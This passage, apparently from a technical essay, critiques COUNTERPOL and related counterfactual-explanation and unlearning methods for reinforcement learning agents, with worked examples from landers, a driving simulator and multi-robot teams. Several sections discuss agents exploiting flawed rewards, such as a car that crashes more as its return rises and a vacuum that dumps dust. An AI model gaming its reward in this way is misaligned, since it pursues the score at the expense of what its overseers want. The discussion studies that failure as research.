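This makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers counted a success if any of ten attempts beat the recorded return. On 20-step segments of lunar landings, the method succeeded for 81% of the test runs, but rerunning the original policy, with no training to improve on the record, succeeded for 61%. When the simulator's gravity varied, the method succeeded for 82% and the original policy for 50%. Adding a rule that switched the engines off whenever the craft was drifting slowly sideways reduced the method's success to 31%, or 42% with varied gravity, below the original policy in both cases.

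The researchers also compared how much return each approach gained per unit of distance. On the landings, their method did better than rerunning the original policy in only 38% of the cases they could compare with fixed gravity, and in 94% with varying gravity. For diabetes, it did better in 67% of cases with one simulated patient and 86% with three.

The test sets contained only 12 landings and 18 hours of treatment. A stronger test would run the recorded and alternative actions in the simulator with the same random numbers. That would show whether the alternative doses would have helped the same patient in the same hour.

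## When the question has a meaningful answer

Given any policy, reward function and target return, COUNTERPOL will usually produce a second policy. The algorithm does not check the conditions that determine whether this second policy explains anything.

### A target that some policy can reach

A question about how to raise performance has an answer only if some policy achieves the higher return. Deshmukh and colleagues set only lower targets for their CartPole policy, which already scores the maximum of 500. In many tasks the maximum is harder to identify, because the best average return is lower than the best return in a single episode. For example, if an agent receives 1 for correctly guessing a hidden fair coin toss and 0 otherwise, a single episode can return 1, but every policy averages 0.5.

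If a user asks for a return of 0.8 anyway, COUNTERPOL has no rule for stopping when the target is unreachable. With batches of 10 episodes and a tolerance of 0.05, it stops only when exactly 8 of the 10 guesses are right, which happens by chance in 4.4% of batches. After 23 checks on average, it outputs a policy that is no better than the original but has an estimated return of 0.8. An exact solver with a model of the environment would prove that no policy can reach the target.

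If policies may choose actions at random, some policy can usually reach any average return between the worst and the best. For example, if two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, a policy can average 0.8 by taking the first action 80% of the time. A policy that must always take the same action can score only 1 or 0, so it makes no sense to ask why it scores 0 rather than 0.8. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they assume policies that choose at random.

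### An agent with habits to explain

A reachable target may still reveal little if the agent has hardly learned anything. The hypothetical lander earns 50 points for braking in time and 50 for steering towards the pad. The half-trained version brakes with probability 0.9 and steers correctly with probability 0.1, so its expected return is 50. An untrained version that does each with probability 0.5 has the same expected return.

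| | Braking and steering now | Nearest policy with a return of 70 | Nearest policy with a return of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained lander | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.96 and 0.44 | 0.56 and 0.04 |
| Untrained lander | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

For the half-trained lander, the upward answer identifies steering as the weakness, and the downward answer identifies braking as the strength. For the untrained lander, neither answer distinguishes between the two skills. The answers show only that braking and steering earn points, which the user could have learned from the reward function.

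For a nearly random agent, the smallest change that would raise performance amounts to learning the task. Rachum and colleagues trained a car in their driving simulator, HighJax, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million steps as it learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. If we asked what would improve the car at the start of training, the answer would probably be to do those two things, which any beginner on that road has to learn.

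The question has the most meaningful answer for half-trained agents with recognisable habits. The lander that plunged halfway down and the walker that knelt on one leg could each have performed better or worse, and a viewer could name what had changed.

### A return that measures what the asker wants

A lander that scores 50 every time has the same expected return as one that scores 200 in half of its landings and −100 in the other half. To reach 100, the steady lander has to improve its ordinary landing, while the erratic one can simply succeed two thirds of the time instead of half, since 200 × 2/3 − 100 × 1/3 = 100. A user who cannot accept a crash would reject that policy even though it meets the target. This user should ask about the probability of a crash, using a reward of 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, as with the rejected loan applications.

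The reward may also favour something the asker does not want. At each step, the car in HighJax earns up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and it loses 1 for a collision. By four million steps of training, it survived 85% of the time. After that it learned to drive faster and crashed more often, but its return increased. Driving at 30 metres per second instead of 20 earns an extra 0.4 per step, so two and a half steps at the higher speed make up for the penalty of a crash, not counting any later reward lost to the crash.

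Suppose a user asks why the car at four million steps doesn't score higher. An upward counterfactual from COUNTERPOL is a checkpoint from further training, so the likely answer is that the car drives too slowly. This answer is correct about the reward, but it is bad advice for anyone who assumed that a higher score meant safer driving.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain why such mismatches are common. For many tasks, it is hard to write a reward that captures what people want. A program can instead learn the reward from people's judgments or demonstrations, but these methods do not reliably recover human values, which differ between people, change over time and depend on context.

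Wehner and colleagues propose a way to inspect a learned reward function. Their method takes part of a recorded run, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a user can guess that the reward function penalises swerving. They tested the method in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people, using a neural network in place of a human user. After learning from these pairs, the network predicted the reward for new runs more accurately, though still not perfectly.

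An upward counterfactual could serve the same purpose. Gajcin and Dusparic mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning. If the smallest change that raises a vacuum cleaner's return makes it eject dust, the user finds a fault in the reward but learns little about how to clean a floor.

### Asking about a behaviour instead

Rachum and colleagues respond to this problem by replacing return with a behaviour measure, which they define as any function

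$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

that assigns a number to each policy in the set Π of all policies. A larger m(π) means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. With a target level m* in place of the target return, the question becomes

$$\pi_{cf} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \big|m(\pi) - m^*\big| + k\, D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

They use "behaviour" to mean a tendency that recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and concerns only certain situations or actions. One of their examples is a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. The song may be a fine choice on any single occasion, so explaining one choice would miss the problem.

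Their examples of measures are averages over a fixed set of observations. For collisions, they picked six situations from recorded drives. In two of them the car turned left and then crashed, in two it turned right, and in two it sped up. If D_L, D_R and D_F are the three pairs of situations, the measure is

$$m_c(\pi) = \tfrac13\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\in D_L}[\pi(\text{left}|o)] + \mathbb{E}_{o\in D_R}[\pi(\text{right}|o)] + \mathbb{E}_{o\in D_F}[\pi(\text{faster}|o)]\Big)$$

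A car that takes the dangerous action with probability 0.9 in three of the situations and 0.5 in the other three has a measure of 0.7. A search would follow the gradient of m_c to bring the measure down to 0.1.

A measure can also include its own contrast. For example, the difference π(a_P|o) − π(a_Q|o) measures how strongly the policy prefers one action, such as overtaking, to another, such as staying in lane, in the same situation.

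Rachum and colleagues proposed this version of COUNTERPOL but did not implement it. They say little about language models, but they suggest measuring flattery by the average probability of the reply "You're right to push back". They name verbosity and refusal rates as other candidates.

They also describe three difficulties in choosing the observations. First, suppose overtaking is measured by the probability of turning left when the next car is 20 metres ahead. A policy that waits until the gap is 10 metres will get a low score, although it overtakes just as often. The smallest change that raises its score would make it turn earlier, which is not what the user asked about. Second, a policy may act arbitrarily in situations it never reaches, so a measure that includes them partly reflects noise. Third, overtaking takes several actions at different times, which a useful measure has to combine.

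The distance term also needs a set of states. If the user averages the distance over ordinary driving, the six dangerous situations barely affect it. A sufficiently flexible policy could then learn six exceptions with almost no increase in distance and otherwise drive as before. If the user averages the distance over the six situations alone, the rest of the driving can change without increasing the distance. The set should therefore include ordinary driving, and the measure should cover many more than six situations.

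A behaviour measure also ignores consequences, because it depends only on action probabilities. A user who cares about the crashes themselves still needs to measure expected return, using a reward that counts crashes.

### A distance that matches what people see

People judge the size of a change by what the agent does, and KL divergence measures something different. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps along a ledge and steps off with probability 0.001 at each step. It reaches the end 90% of the time. If the probability rises to 0.02, it reaches the end 13% of the time, but the divergence between the two policies is only 0.016 in each state. That is smaller than the average divergence of 0.046 for the nearest policy that raised the coin agent's return from 0.5 to 0.6.

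The divergence can also be large when a robot's behavior looks the same to a viewer. If two buttons do exactly the same thing, and the robot switches from pressing the left one 90% of the time to pressing the right one 90% of the time, the divergence is 1.76, more than a hundred times larger than on the ledge.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on agents that exploit flaws in their reward, reports a case like the ledge in simulated glucose monitoring, where policies with similar action probabilities led to vastly different glucose levels in the patient. The paper recommends comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. This comparison would detect the change on the ledge, because the second robot seldom reaches the far end. In the paper's five environments, penalising changes in occupancy consistently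 prevented exploitation better than penalising changes in action probabilities. The tests did not examine whether people find policies with similar occupancy easier to compare.

A better distance measure cannot make up for a flawed reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds by comparing a safe policy, one that exploits the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. Each policy's score is its return under the flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy distance from the safe policy. In many cases, no value of λ gave the policy trained on the true reward the highest score.

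For example, suppose that under the flawed reward the safe policy returns 10, the truly better one returns 12 at a distance of 4, and the exploiting one returns 20 at a distance of 5. The better policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 0.5, and beats the exploiting one only if λ is above 8.

Suppose the search is now for the nearest policy with a return of 12. One candidate takes a fifth of its visits from the exploiting policy and four fifths from the safe one, so its return is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12. With a divergence such as KL, mixing in the safe policy's visits reduces the distance at least in proportion, so this candidate is at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 away. The search would therefore select a policy that exploits the reward some of the time instead of the truly better policy, which is 4 away.

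KL divergence also rules out stopping a behavior, which people find a very simple change. Suppose the music service plays *The Final Countdown* with probability 0.1 whatever the query, and an engineer lowers that probability without changing the relative frequency of the other songs.

| New probability of the song | KL divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 |
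| 0.0001 | 0.60 |
| 0 | infinite |

Each tenfold reduction in the song's probability adds about 0.23 to the divergence. Removing the song altogether gives a divergence of only 0.11 when measured from the new policy to the original, but the divergence in that direction is infinite if the new policy introduces an action that the original never took. The total variation distance avoids both problems, and is 0.1 for removing the song.

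### Someone who can test the change and make it

COUNTERPOL can run thousands of bad landings in a simulator without risk. A downward search on real patients or real roads would mean deliberately trying worse and worse policies, which nobody should do for the sake of an explanation. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest off-policy estimation, which can sometimes use recorded episodes instead of new ones.

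The standard form of this technique weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The weights multiply over the steps. If the new policy makes every action in a 100-step episode 10% more likely, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such episodes will dominate the estimate. The records also contain nothing about actions the original policy never took. Recorded data can therefore support answers about short episodes and slight changes, but long episodes need a simulator or a reliable model.

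Someone must be able to adopt the policy that a search finds. A developer can adopt it immediately, because COUNTERPOL outputs a working network. But a developer who only wanted an agent that lands better could continue training the current one. The explanation is useful for other decisions, such as whether the agent needs a different reward or more training on landing, and which of its behaviors to protect in the next update.

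A rejected loan applicant cannot retrain the bank's system. Gajcin and Dusparic say that an explanation for the applicant must be actionable, which excludes advice to change one's race, age or country of origin. In reinforcement learning, the rules of the environment can also make a feature unchangeable. If the agent's state includes the position of the goal, an explanation that proposes moving the goal is useless when nobody can move it. Gajcin and Dusparic also ask for recourse, a sequence of permitted actions that leads to the desired situation. In the strategy game StarCraft, a player who asks why the agent did not attack might learn that the agent would first have to build an army.

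*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) searches for explanations that meet these requirements. It explains why an agent did not take an action by finding a state in which the agent would take it. It measures reachability by the number of actions needed to get to that state, because two states may look almost identical and still be many actions apart. It also favors sequences that the agent would be likely to follow, and those after which the agent usually takes the action in question. The method replays each sequence several times to estimate how often this happens, because circumstances may change on the way. For example, a bank may tighten its conditions while the applicant is still trying to raise her income.

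The method was tested on two small grid tasks. In a user study, it helped people understand and predict the agents' behaviour better than the image-conversion method described earlier did. Like COUNTERPOL, it needs access to the environment.

A counterfactual policy can still help a loan applicant if it describes her own conduct, as in the example of the impatient client. She can decide to resubmit her application instead of giving up. But the advice to resubmit with probability 0.86 makes sense only for an organisation that handles many clients, because an individual who receives a request for rework will either resubmit or not.

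KL divergence does not measure whether a change is practical for the person making it. Braking slightly earlier in every state and learning one new manoeuvre might be equally far from the original policy. A developer editing the network would not care which one the search returned, but a human pilot who has to copy the improvement might find the new manoeuvre much harder.

### Does a lower target make an agent unlearn a skill?

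Deshmukh and colleagues write that lowering the target return can be "a robust way to unlearn" skills, and give the lander's slow start as an example. But a return is a single total, so the user cannot specify which skill should get worse.

Suppose the hypothetical lander has learned both skills, braking and steering correctly with probability 0.9 each, and returns 90. An engineer wants it to unlearn braking but keep its steering. If the probability of braking falls to 0.1, the return falls to 50 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9 = 50, so the engineer sets 50 as the target. The nearest policy with that return lowers both probabilities to 0.5, because its total divergence is 0.74, compared with 1.76 for unlearning braking alone. The search has therefore made steering worse, which the engineer wanted to avoid, and the lander still brakes half of the time.

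The real lander showed a similar effect. With a target of 0, it no longer started slowly, but it also fell freely and missed the area between the flags. If the aim was to remove the slow start, the other changes were unwanted side effects.

Research on unlearning begins by naming what the agent should forget. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, consider an agent trained in several environments, one of whose owners withdraws permission. The agent might be a navigation system that has learned the locations of restricted areas. Let S_u be the states of the environment to be forgotten, and Q_π(s) the list of expected returns for each action in state s. One of their two methods looks for a new policy π′ that minimises

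$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s)\|_\infty\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \notin S_u}\big[\|Q_{\pi'}(s) - Q_{\pi}(s)\|_\infty\big]$$

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the list. The left term drives returns in the forgotten environment towards zero, and the right term keeps returns elsewhere as they were. A lower overall return guarantees neither. An agent that scores 100 in each of five environments would average 80 if it forgot one completely, but also if it got 20% worse in all five.

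Ye and colleagues also test whether the agent has forgotten the environment. An observer watches the agent act and tries to reconstruct how the environment works. If the reconstruction is much less accurate than it was before unlearning, they count the unlearning as successful.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Must Change*, study a case closer to a skill, in which a team of agents must give up one way of cooperating, such as one robot blocking a doorway while another passes through. A logical formula defines this behavior, regardless of which robots play the two roles. The new policy must keep the behavior rare even in the test situation most likely to produce it, and the tests include unfamiliar starting positions and partners that try to provoke it. The policy's return on everything else must also not fall by more than a set amount.

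One experiment compared the original team of robots with two remedies. The first was a shield that blocks forbidden actions as the robots run. The second was CARVE, the paper's own method, which changes the networks and trains the robots to find other ways of completing the task.

| | Highest rate of the habit in any test situation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| Shield | 0.341 | 29.6 |
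| CARVE | 0.340 | 158.2 |

The shield and CARVE suppressed the habit equally well, but the shield lowered the return by more than a third while CARVE more than tripled it. A user who tried to remove the habit by lowering the target return would have searched in the wrong direction. With either remedy, the habit still appeared in a third of runs in the worst situation. Wu and colleagues report that, across five sets of tasks, CARVE reduced the worst-case rate by 83.3% on average, with a median loss of 5.9% in task performance.

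A behaviour measure would bring COUNTERPOL closer to these requirements. If m(π) is the probability that the lander brakes in time, the nearest policy with m(π) = 0.1 leaves steering at 0.9, because changing steering would not affect m(π). If the two skills affected each other, the user would also need to set a minimum return from everything else and check that the lander does not resume braking in unfamiliar situations.

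Even then, COUNTERPOL would not meet the strictest standard. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, require that after a user's data is deleted, the result be indistinguishable from what the algorithm would have produced if that user had never taken part. For tasks with a finite table of states and actions, their training algorithm can meet this standard with a fraction of the expected computation of retraining from scratch. COUNTERPOL starts from a copy of the original network, whose weights reflect all of its training data, and lowering the return does not remove the influence of any particular part of that data.
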